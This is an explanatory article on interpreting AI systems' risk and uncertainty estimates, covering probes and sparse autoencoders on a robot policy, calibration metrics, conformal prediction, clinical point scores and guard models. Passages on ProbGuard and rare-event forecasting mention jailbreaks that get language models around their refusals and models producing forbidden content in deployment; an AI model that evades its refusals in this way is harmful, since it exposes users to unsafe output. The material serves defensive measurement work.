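# Interpreting an AI system's estimates of risk and uncertainty

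## What estimates of risk and uncertainty are, and where an AI system holds them

Many AI systems estimate how dangerous a situation is, or how likely their own answers are to be wrong. For example, a hospital tool estimates the chance that a patient will die or be severely disabled. A monitor on a robot scores each movement for signs of impending failure. Interpreting such an estimate means finding out what produced it, in terms the person supervising the system can check and act on.

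*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. A neural network, called the policy, turns each camera image and a written instruction into the arm's next movement. In this case, the gripper closes short of the bowl. The paper uses the failure to show how little an observer learns from watching, since the policy may have got the bowl's position wrong, or may have had it right and started to close the gripper too soon.

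An operator, the person who supervises the robot and can accept, reject or override what it does, would have wanted to know three things a moment earlier: how likely the attempt was to fail or break something, how likely the network was to be wrong about where the bowl was, and what those two numbers came from. A high chance of breakage is a reason to stop the arm, while a doubtful position may only be a reason to move the camera.

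### Danger in the world and error in the system

A risk estimate is a system's estimate of how likely a stated harm or failure is, given a situation or an action. An uncertainty estimate is its estimate of how likely its own prediction or answer is to be wrong. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk more broadly, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Under the narrower definition, severity enters only through the choice of harm, so a 2% chance of a dropped bowl and a 2% chance of a crushed hand are equal risk estimates, and readers need to know which harm the number refers to.

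Risk can be high when uncertainty is low, and the reverse. If a person's fingers are around a glass that the robot has gripped thousands of times, the risk is high and there is little uncertainty about it. If the object is a soft toy alone on a table, in a shape the robot's network has never encountered, the network may well be wrong about it, but a mistake would do no harm.

The CRASH tool estimates outcomes after a traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it puts the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that interval means high risk. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, contrast this with an interval of 0.081 to 0.891, which would be much less useful to a doctor. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating conformal prediction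 with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, describe a model that sorts people into four groups, by high or low risk of coronary artery disease and by high or low certainty. A prediction counts as certain when the method can rule out one of the two possible diagnoses at a chosen error rate.

An estimate of risk already implies some uncertainty. A system that must answer yes or no, and that puts the chance of harm at 0.5, should expect to be wrong half the time; at 0.99 it should expect to be wrong one time in a hundred. The CRASH interval adds doubt about the 0.59 itself. Accounting for that doubt can change the estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a patient who would choose a biopsy if the risk of prostate cancer were 0.05 or more. The fitted equation gives 0.051. If the analyst refits the equation on many resampled versions of the data and averages the results,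 the risk is 0.047, and the advice changes from biopsy to no biopsy.

### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the terms to the Latin *alea* (the rolling of dice) and the Greek *episteme* (knowledge). In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the question about the word. They also borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or quite unsure of a 20% estimate based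 on little data.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty have different remedies. More training data, or a person who knows the case, can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains unless somebody changes what the system measures, for instance by switching to a more reliable clinical test, as Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*.

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty also helps an operator judge how far to rely on an explanation. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of an analyst who uses an image classifier to identify enemy vehicles and can see which part of each image led to the label. For one vehicle, it was the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so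 discounts the label. Another vehicle has a new pattern that was in none of the training images. The explanation for that label may be meaningless, because the network has learned nothing that applies to the image, and the analyst could tell this only from a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The boundary between the two kinds is less firm than the definitions suggest. A coin toss stops being pure chance for anyone who knows the coin's full physical state. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar point with two groups of cases that overlap when the model receives one measured input but separate cleanly when it receives a second. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention that depends on the type of model and the chosen inputs. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric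 and Epistemic Uncertainty*, criticise the terms more strongly. They find that researchers use "aleatoric" for noise in the training data, noise in the evaluation data and the uncertainty a model would keep after unlimited data, which can all differ. The terms are useful for thinking about what to do next, but a figure labelled "epistemic" means little until its maker states the model, the inputs and the calculation.

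### Where to find an estimate

Some systems output the estimate directly, as CRASH does by printing a percentage. A user can also ask a language model how sure it is, and the answer is called a verbal confidence. *FPC-VLA* (2025) describes a similar method for robot arms. Whenever the gripper command changes by more than a set amount, a separate model receives the current camera image and is asked whether the arm should close its gripper in the next step and, if not, how to correct the movement. The model replies in words.

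Other estimates have to be calculated from a system's outputs. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as the foundation of a family of methods, on the reasoning that a more probable sentence is less uncertain. One can also ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, or train several models and measure how much their predictions differ.

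Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe how such calculations can mislead. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but they split the probability between them, so a low probability for one may reflect the choice of wording rather than doubt about the answer. Several models can agree on the same wrong answer. And a classifier whose scores must sum to one cannot output "none of the above", so a program that reads handwritten digits will label an image of a squashed bug as a digit.

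Finally, a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, may carry information about danger or error that never reaches the output. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides methods by the access they require. Anyone who can send a model questions can ask for its confidence or compare repeated answers, but reading token probabilities or internal states requires access to the model's internals. The paper also stresses that for an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, a confidence score on the final result comes too late to prevent anything, so the operator needs an estimate while the task is still running.

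### From activations to something readable

A robot's policy computes thousands of activations at every step. Suppose there are only three, and that just before the gripper closes they are 0.8, −1.2 and 2.2.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations as a weighted sum. To train one, researchers record activations over many attempts, label each attempt a success or a failure, and fit the weights that best separate the two. Say the weights come out as −1, 0.5 and 1, with a constant of −0.4:

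score = (−1 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −1.2) + (1 × 2.2) − 0.4 = 0.4

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a probability of about 0.60 that the attempt fails, which is a risk estimate. If the labels had instead recorded whether the network had the bowl's position right, the same calculation would have given an uncertainty estimate.

The probe gives a number without explaining it. Its terms are −0.8, −0.6 and 2.2, so the last activation affected the result most, but nobody can say what that activation represents. A network represents more quantities than it has activations in a layer, so each activation mixes parts of several quantities, and a single quantity, such as the state of the gripper, is spread over several activations. Researchers call this superposition.

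A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo the mixing. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few internal features from a large learned set. An internal feature is a direction in the activations, a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly, and it tends to correspond to one concept. Training needs no labels. It penalises errors in rebuilding the original activations and the total strength of the features in use, which leaves most features at zero for any given input.

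Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the idea with six internal features: arm approaching the bowl, gripper near the bowl, gripper closing next, bowl grasped, bowl lifted, and arm going down next. With those names and the three invented activations, the rewriting might be

(0.8, −1.2, 2.2) = 2 × (0, −0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, 0, 0.6)

where (0, −0.6, 0.8) is "gripper closing next" and (0.8, 0, 0.6) is "arm approaching the bowl". The remaining four are at zero, "gripper near the bowl" among them. Now the probe's score has parts with names. Applying the weights to each pattern, "gripper closing next" adds 1.0 and "arm approaching the bowl" takes off 0.2, and with the constant of −0.4 the total is 0.4 again. The puzzle of the misplaced grip also has a candidate answer. The closing feature is on while the nearness feature is off, and Ahmed and colleagues read that combination as a decision to close too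 early, not as a poor estimate of the bowl's position.

The names given to features need separate evidence. People often name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest and writing down what they have in common. Ahmed and colleagues instead fix the list of concepts beforehand. They keep a name only if the concept is true almost every time the feature fires, and they check this again on attempts they did not use to choose the name.

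Even a good name for a feature shows only that the feature and the concept occur together. Researchers can test whether the feature affects behaviour by steering, which means changing the activations along the feature's direction and checking whether the behaviour changes as the name predicts. For example, raising "gripper closing next" from 2 to 5 would change the three activations to 0.8, −3.0 and 4.6. If the gripper then closes in scenes where it otherwise would not, and equally large changes in random directions have no such effect, the network does use that direction to control the gripper. Similarly, a probe that predicts failure well shows that the activations carry information about failure, but the network may not use that information.

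### Two routes and the order of work

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses "interpretability" to cover both working out how existing systems reach their decisions and designing systems whose decisions are easy to follow. Designing such a system produces an interpretable model, whose calculation a person can follow from inputs to output. CRASH is an example, since its logistic regression is a weighted sum like the probe, but with facts about a patient as its terms. Inspecting an existing system starts with an opaque model, such as a large neural network, whose calculation nobody can follow directly. This often produces a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method generates after training.

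Researchers disagree about when inspection is good enough. Tomsett and colleagues report that some accept only interpretable models where the stakes are high, partly because post-hoc explanations are so hard to validate. But images, sound and ordinary language are not short lists of measured quantities, and neural networks do well on them because they learn their own features. A weighted sum of a million pixels would be interpretable in form but useless. The two approaches can also be combined. Ahmed and colleagues build a failure alarm that is a plain weighted sum, and its inputs are the recent activity of named internal features inside an opaque network.

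On either route, it makes sense to test the estimate before explaining it. The tests should cover calibration (whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and AUROC (how well a score ranks dangerous cases above safe ones). Bhatt and colleagues make calibration a precondition for showing uncertainty to anyone, since a badly calibrated estimate misleads people however clearly it is displayed.

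An explanation of an estimate also needs to be tested for faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what actually produced the estimate. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from the accuracy of the decision. An explanation can be true or false whether or not the answer is right.

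Presentation comes last because it depends on who will read the result and what they can do about it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that human overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. A sound estimate can still fail at this stage. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a breast-cancer model whose 95% intervals are so wide that they suggest possible early cancer in many healthy patients, which leads doctors to override the model every time.

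## Testing whether an estimate is accurate enough to be worth explaining

In the robot example, the failure probe gave a probability of 0.60, and its named parts accounted for the whole figure. Suppose researchers collect every attempt that the probe rated at about 0.60 and find that only one in five failed. The names and weights would still describe the calculation correctly, but an operator who read that the gripper was closing too early would have a persuasive reason to stop an arm that would usually have succeeded. This is why the accuracy test comes first. It requires only a list of estimates and their outcomes, from cases not used in training, and no knowledge of how the system works.

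### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 ways to compare estimates with outcomes. Calibration error and the Brier score are among the most common. AUROC additionally tests whether the estimates rank cases correctly.

A hypothetical system answers 200 questions and attaches a confidence to each answer. It assigns 90% confidence to 100 of the answers, of which 80 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 100, of which 60 are right.

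Calibration error sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and averages the gap between confidence and success, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |fraction right − average confidence|
= 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

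Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²
= (80 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.9² + 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 200 = 0.205

AUROC takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. There are 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so 8,400 pairs. In 3,200 of them the right answer has 90% and the wrong one 60%, and another 4,000 are ties:

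AUROC = (3,200 + 0.5 × 4,000) / 8,400 ≈ 0.62

For a risk estimate the arithmetic is the same, with "harm occurred" in place of "answer was right".

Changing the stated confidences while leaving the answers alone shows what each score misses.

| Confidence given to the two groups | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (the original) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
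| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 9% and 6% | 0.625 | 0.598 | 0.62 |

A system that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding which answers to check. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. But AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so dividing every confidence by ten leaves it unchanged. An operator who stops a robot arm whenever the estimated risk exceeds 5% needs the values to be right as well as the order.

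Either fault worsens the Brier score, so the score alone doesn't show which one is present. Lane describes how to split it into reliability (the calibration part), resolution (how far the groups differ from the overall rate) and the uncertainty in the outcomes. Here that gives 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205. The largest term, 0.210, depends only on the share of answers that are right (70%), not on the confidences.

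Calibration error also depends on the bins. If the 60% group had got 70 right instead of 60, its error would be 0.10 in one direction and the 90% group's would be 0.10 in the other. Putting all 200 answers in one bin would then give an average confidence of 75%, a success rate of 75% and no measured error. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can hide miscalibration but never add to it. With limited data, chance can also make a system look miscalibrated. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the measured error is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. On 200 answers split as above, such a model would show an error of about 0.03 on average, so 0.05 is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks. The 90% group alone is stronger evidence, because a system that was right 90% of the time would get 80 or fewer right out of 100 only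 about once in 500 tries.

### Separating chance from ignorance

None of these scores shows whether doubt comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. The usual method for separating the two trains an ensemble, several versions of a model that differ in their random starting points, and compares their predictions. It measures uncertainty as entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

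This is zero when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. The decomposition is then

total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + their disagreement

where the total is the entropy of the members' average prediction. Users of the method read the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic.

Suppose two models each estimate a 50% chance of failure. Their average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's estimate also has an entropy of 1 bit, so none of the total comes from disagreement, and the method labels all of it aleatoric. Now suppose one model estimates 0% and the other 100%. The average and the total are the same, but each estimate has zero entropy, so the whole bit comes from disagreement. The method therefore suggests that more data would help in the second case but not in the first.

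Real ensembles rarely separate the two parts so cleanly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found the two parts so strongly correlated that they measured nearly the same thing. Some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous images can also be hard to learn, but the arithmetic adds to it. With two outcomes, total uncertainty cannot exceed 1 bit, so if the members average 0.9 bits, at most 0.1 is left for disagreement, however little they have learned. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) shows this effect on artificial data, where the method underestimates epistemic uncertainty exactly where the labels are noisiest.

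*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes a second limit, which applies to confident estimates. Suppose two models put the average risk of failure at 5%. Their estimates differ most if one is 0% and the other is 10%. The total uncertainty is then 0.286 bits and the average entropy is 0.235 bits, so the decomposition labels at least 82% of the uncertainty "aleatoric", whatever its real cause. With twenty models and the same average, one estimate could be 100% and the other nineteen 0%, and all of the uncertainty would then come from disagreement. In general, the restriction applies where the average entropy is below 1/N bits, for N models. Low risk estimates from small ensembles, which are common in safety work, fall in this region.

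The paper also reports tests on image classifiers of increasing size, with three classes of image withheld from training in each dataset. The supposedly aleatoric part often detected images from the withheld classes better than disagreement did, although disagreement ought to be the better signal for them. As the networks grew, disagreement shrank to about a fifth of the total, and adding members to the ensemble raised its share again. Total entropy may still be a useful warning, but an operator should not use the split alone to decide whether to collect more data or accept the risk. A better check is to add data and see whether the supposedly epistemic part falls.

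### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to correct afterwards for possible errors in a model's probabilities. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the steps, which could go as follows for the robot arm and a 90% target.

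1. Set aside 99 attempts with known results that the model did not train on. These are the calibration data.
2. Score each one by how wrong the model was: 1 minus the probability it gave to what actually happened.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. The rank is (99 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up if necessary. Say this score is 0.7.
4. For a new attempt, keep every outcome whose own score would be 0.7 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 0.3.

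If the model gives a new attempt an 85% chance of failure, the set contains only "failure". If it gives a 60% chance, the set contains both outcomes, so the operator knows that the model can't rule out either one at this error rate. The coronary artery model in the previous section sorts people into certain and uncertain groups in this way.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time if the new attempt comes from the same source as the 99. In that case, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the model is bad, but a bad model's sets are too large to be useful.

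The 90% is an average, so it can hide much higher error rates in some groups. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine sets that meet the target by always being right for group A, which makes up 90% of people, and always wrong for group B. Similarly, if only 5% of a robot's attempts fail, sets that always contain only "success" have 95% coverage but miss every failure. Calibrating successes and failures separately, with a threshold for each, addresses this problem. Coverage also varies with which cases happen to be drawn for calibration. With 1,000 calibration cases, it typically falls between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about that many.

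A shift between the calibration data and the cases in use removes the guarantee, because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect on eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms. Lee calibrated the models on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on orders from later in the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage on the later orders ranged from 12% to 99.9%, against a target of 90%. In the worst cases, the sets became smaller as they became less accurate, so an operator who took a small set as a sign of certainty would have been most reassured where the method was failing.

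Standard tests for shift flagged all eight tasks and gave almost no indication of which would collapse. A better sign was whether the model relied mainly on one input variable. In two of the three worst tasks, the model relied on the sales document's number, and almost none of the later numbers had occurred in training. This diagnostic worked for the type of decision-tree model Lee used, but poorly for neural networks. Adjusting the threshold as results came in restored much of the coverage but made the sets larger. For one task, they grew to include at least 74% of the 459 possible answers.

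Safety classifiers have the same weakness. One standard repair gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. Leong (2026) found in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that the weighting step collapsed for three of four classifiers without any visible error. For one of them, compressing the inputs to 32 numbers before computing the weights raised coverage by 33 percentage points on data that had drifted over time. Anyone who relies on a conformal guarantee therefore has to keep collecting true outcomes during use and check the coverage directly.

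### Harms too rare to count

All of these tests need cases in which the harm happened. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the expected number of such cases is the number of tests times the probability of the harm. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 test conversations will probably contain no example. Finding no misbehaviour in those 10,000 rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000. A model that has a hundred million conversations a day could therefore pass this test and still misbehave 30,000 times a day. For this reason, Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect behaviour that nobody saw in development to become prominent in use.

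Ordinary scores also make estimates of rare harms look more accurate than they are. Lane notes that calibration error depends on the size of the probabilities. If a system gives a harm a 0.1% chance and it happens 1% of the time, the estimate is ten times too low, yet the calibration error is 0.009, far better than the 0.05 in the worked example. The Brier score shrinks in the same way. *ITU-DESC* (2026) predicts dementia, which 1,138 of its 50,041 test subjects developed. A forecast of 2.27% for everyone would score 0.022 without distinguishing between people. The paper therefore reports a scaled score, 1 − (Brier score / score of the constant forecast), which is zero for a model that does no better than the constant forecast. On this scale, the 200 answers above score only 0.02.

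A rare-event model in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) shows that good overall scores can be misleading. It has a Brier score of 0.004, an AUROC of 0.85 and nearly perfect average calibration. But the paper's other results imply that the event happens in about 0.6% of cases, so forecasting 0.6% for every case would already give a Brier score of 0.006. If an alarm is set to go off at 5% risk, the model catches half of the events, and about four in five of its alarms are false.

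Conformal prediction also needs enough positive cases. Setting a separate threshold for harmful cases at the 90% level requires at least nine of them. With only eight, the threshold would have to be the ninth-ranked score, which doesn't exist. Whenever there are fewer than nine, the threshold is infinite, so the method can never rule the harm out and must send every case to a person. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) gives a medical example with 31 calibration cases, of which about seven would be expected to be positive.

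When an event is rare, adding test cases helps only slowly. In simulations, *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) needed about 10,000 cases to include 100 positives when the event rate was 1 in 100, and about a million when it was 1 in 10,000. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect ways to test these estimates.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. They send a model random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts and repeat. If two rounds each keep the top tenth, and 30% of the final group crosses the danger threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. As few as 200 test prompts can be enough. However, the prompts are strings of tokens drawn by a formula, not requests from users, and the researchers present their probabilities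 as a common measure for comparing models, not as forecasts of what will happen in use. They also studied very long and repetitive responses, which waste computing power, rather than harmful content.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) instead takes the openings of real past conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations and, for GPT-5.4, fixed their forecasts before seeing any data from its release. This makes the test unusually strong, because nobody could adjust the forecasts to fit the results. The simulation beat estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of forbidden content. Its advantage came where the rate of misbehaviour changed by half or more between models. Where rates were stable, assuming the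 previous model's rate was more often closer. AlgeriaTech News gives the study's typical error as a factor of 1.5, with some errors near tenfold, and its limit of detection as about 1 in 200,000 messages. There is still no direct way to check forecasts of rarer misbehaviour before release.

### ProbGuard

Guard models are classifiers that check what a language model reads or writes. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that calibration error varied considerably among these models. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the error was generally higher when guard models judged the prompt than when they judged the response.

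In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) aim to produce a calibrated risk estimate while a response is still being written. They define the risk as the probability that the response will turn out unsafe if continued from its current point. To measure it, they stop a language model after a few tokens, let it finish the response 16 times, and have a judge model label each version safe or unsafe. If 12 of the 16 are unsafe, the risk is 0.75. ProbGuard is a second language model that learns to predict this fraction from the prompt and the probabilities of the 50 most likely candidates for each token so far. It does not need the first model's activations.

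After ten tokens, ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score of 14 methods in all nine combinations of three language models and three sets of prompts, and the lowest calibration error in eight of them. For one model and dataset, its Brier score was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best alternative.

This "Brier score" compares the prediction with the fraction out of 16, while the one defined above compares it with a single outcome. If the true risk were 0.5 every time, a perfect forecaster would score 0.25 on the ordinary version and about 0.016 on this one. The comparison also favours ProbGuard, because it was trained on these fractions while ordinary guard models were trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Huang and colleagues trained another version on the same fractions using only the chosen tokens, without the token probabilities, and it scored 0.016 on the same model and dataset. Most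 of the improvement there seems to come from having a probability as the training target. The token probabilities helped more on a language model that ProbGuard had not been trained on.

The judge also makes errors. On one dataset, it labelled 5.8% of harmless responses unsafe. At that rate, a prompt whose continuations are all harmless would have a measured risk of about 6%, and ProbGuard would count as well calibrated for predicting 6%. Testing against the same judge cannot reveal this error, so some of the continuations would need human labels.

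Used as an alarm, ProbGuard cut the average success rate of six jailbreak methods from 54% to 0.8% on one set of harmful requests and from 38% to 0.7% on another. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for harmless requests, so operators cannot tell how much ordinary use the alarm would interrupt. The model card advises users to validate ProbGuard on their own kind of data and, where the stakes are high, to check the full response as well.

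## Building a risk score from parts a person can read

ProbGuard is itself a language model, so an operator who sees a risk of 0.75 cannot follow the calculation. When the inputs are a manageable number of measured quantities, researchers can build an interpretable model instead. Its estimate is a sum of parts, and a person can examine and dispute each one.

### Point scores

A point score is the simplest such model. Each input is usually a yes-or-no question worth a small whole number of points, and a table turns the total into a probability. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 1928 score for predicting who would do well on parole. Medical staff still rely on many such scores, partly because they can work them out without a computer.

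One of them, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk of a seizure in hospital patients who are having an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of brain activity. Some seizures show up only on an EEG, but continuous recording takes a lot of labour and equipment, so hospitals need to know which patients to keep monitoring. The score's name is a reminder of its six items.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than **2 H**z (twice a second) | 1 |
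| **E**pileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| **L**ateralised patterns (repeating on one side of the brain, or independently on both) | 1 |
| **P**lus features (extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a lateralised pattern) | 1 |
| An earlier **s**eizure, known or suspected | 1 |
| **B**rief rhythmic bursts that may themselves be seizures | **2** |

Suppose a patient had a seizure before the recording began, and the EEG shows discharges on one side of the brain that repeat 2.5 times a second. The patient gets one point each for the seizure, the lateralised pattern and the pattern's speed. Three points correspond to a 50% risk.

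The probabilities come from the logistic function, with a constant of −3:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 3)))

Each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7. A doctor who doubts that the earlier episode was a seizure can subtract its point and see the estimated risk fall to 27%.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals.

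| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Patients who had a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The AUROC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit that the researchers had set for clinical use. But at every score from 1 upwards, seizures were 2 to 7 percentage points more common than predicted. One possible reason is that 22% of these patients had a seizure, compared with 12.5% in the data used to build the score.

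Clinicians can use the score to decide how long to monitor a patient. Among patients who scored 0 after an hour of recording and had no seizure in that hour, about 3% had one within 72 hours, so an hour is enough for them. Struck and colleagues recommend 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for 2 or more. The probabilities apply only to seizures. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether the score also relates to waking up and to death in hospital, but using it to predict either outcome would need separate validation.

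### Choosing the points

Experts used to choose the points in a risk score, or statisticians fitted a logistic regression and rounded its weights to whole numbers. Rounding can do a lot of damage. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. This removes half of the variables from the score, although together they could have added 0.85 to a patient's log-odds.

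A common remedy is to multiply all the weights before rounding, so that the largest becomes 5. This keeps the small weights but makes the predicted risks too extreme. Here the multiplier would be about 3.4, which would raise a risk of 73% (log-odds of 1) to about 97%. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) tested this remedy on data about people released from prison. The rescaled score predicted rearrest with an AUROC of 0.692, almost as good as the 0.699 of the paper's own method, but its calibration error was 24.2%, compared with 2.4% for the paper's method.

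Their method, RiskSLIM, produced 2HELPS2B from 5,427 recordings with 87 input variables each. It looks directly for the whole-number points that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × (number of variables used)

where sᵢ is the total for case i, including the constant, and yᵢ is 1 if the harm occurred and −1 if it did not. The first term, the logistic loss, is large when the score is confident and wrong. The second makes each extra variable pay for itself through a better fit.

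There are about 500 trillion ways to choose six of 87 variables and give each a non-zero whole number from −5 to 5, too many to try one by one. RiskSLIM replaces the curved loss with a set of flat surfaces that never rise above it. These are much easier to minimise, and no score can have a loss below their minimum. The program divides the possible scores into regions and discards any region where this lower limit is above the loss of the best score found so far. If the best score's loss equals the overall limit, no better score exists for those data and requirements. On six public datasets, with at most five variables and 20 minutes of computing, the program proved this for two. For the other four, the gap between the best score's loss and the limit was 3.5% to 27.8%.

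The proof is useful when people add their own requirements. Neurologists asked for a shorter seizure score that used at most four variables, never treated an earlier seizure as lowering the risk, and didn't require doctors to check several thresholds for one pattern. The best score that met all the requirements had an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.819 for 2HELPS2B. Because RiskSLIM had proved that score optimal on the training data, the neurologists could attribute the difference to their requirements rather than to a poor search.

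FasterRisk gives up this proof to run faster and offer several models to choose from. It builds a model one variable at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. Then it swaps single variables to find other models that fit nearly as well. Finally, it tries about 20 multipliers on each model's weights and rounds the weights one at a time, in the order that harms the fit least. Unlike the older remedy, it divides the total by the same multiplier before calculating the risk, so the multiplier doesn't exaggerate the probabilities. Each point can also change the risk by a smaller amount. In RiskSLIM a point always multiplies the odds by 2.7, while in one of FasterRisk's breast-cancer scores it multiplies them by about 1.4.

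Liu and colleagues print two scores that FasterRisk learned from the same mammography data. Both use a lesion's irregular shape, its margin and whether the patient is 60 or over. The first also subtracts two points for an oval shape, while the second ignores oval shapes and adds a point for an age of 45 or over. Their AUROCs on test data are 0.853 and 0.859. For a 65-year-old with an oval lesion and a clearly bounded margin, the totals are

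first score: −2 − 5 + 3 = −4, a risk of 13.8%
second score: −5 + 1 + 3 = −1, a risk of 21.9%

Both calculations are easy to follow, and the data give little reason to prefer either. A person who reads only one learns why that score gave 13.8%, but not that an equally good score would have given one and a half times that risk. The two-point deduction also does not show that oval lesions are safer once the other facts are known. A doctor may still have good reasons to choose one score over another, and Liu and colleagues present this choice as an advantage of having many scores.

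### Additive models and the asthma case

A point score handles age badly, because the risk has to jump on a birthday and stay flat in between. A single weight for age is not much better, since every year then adds the same amount. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, knows of no medical or criminal-justice model in which that would be appropriate. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve:

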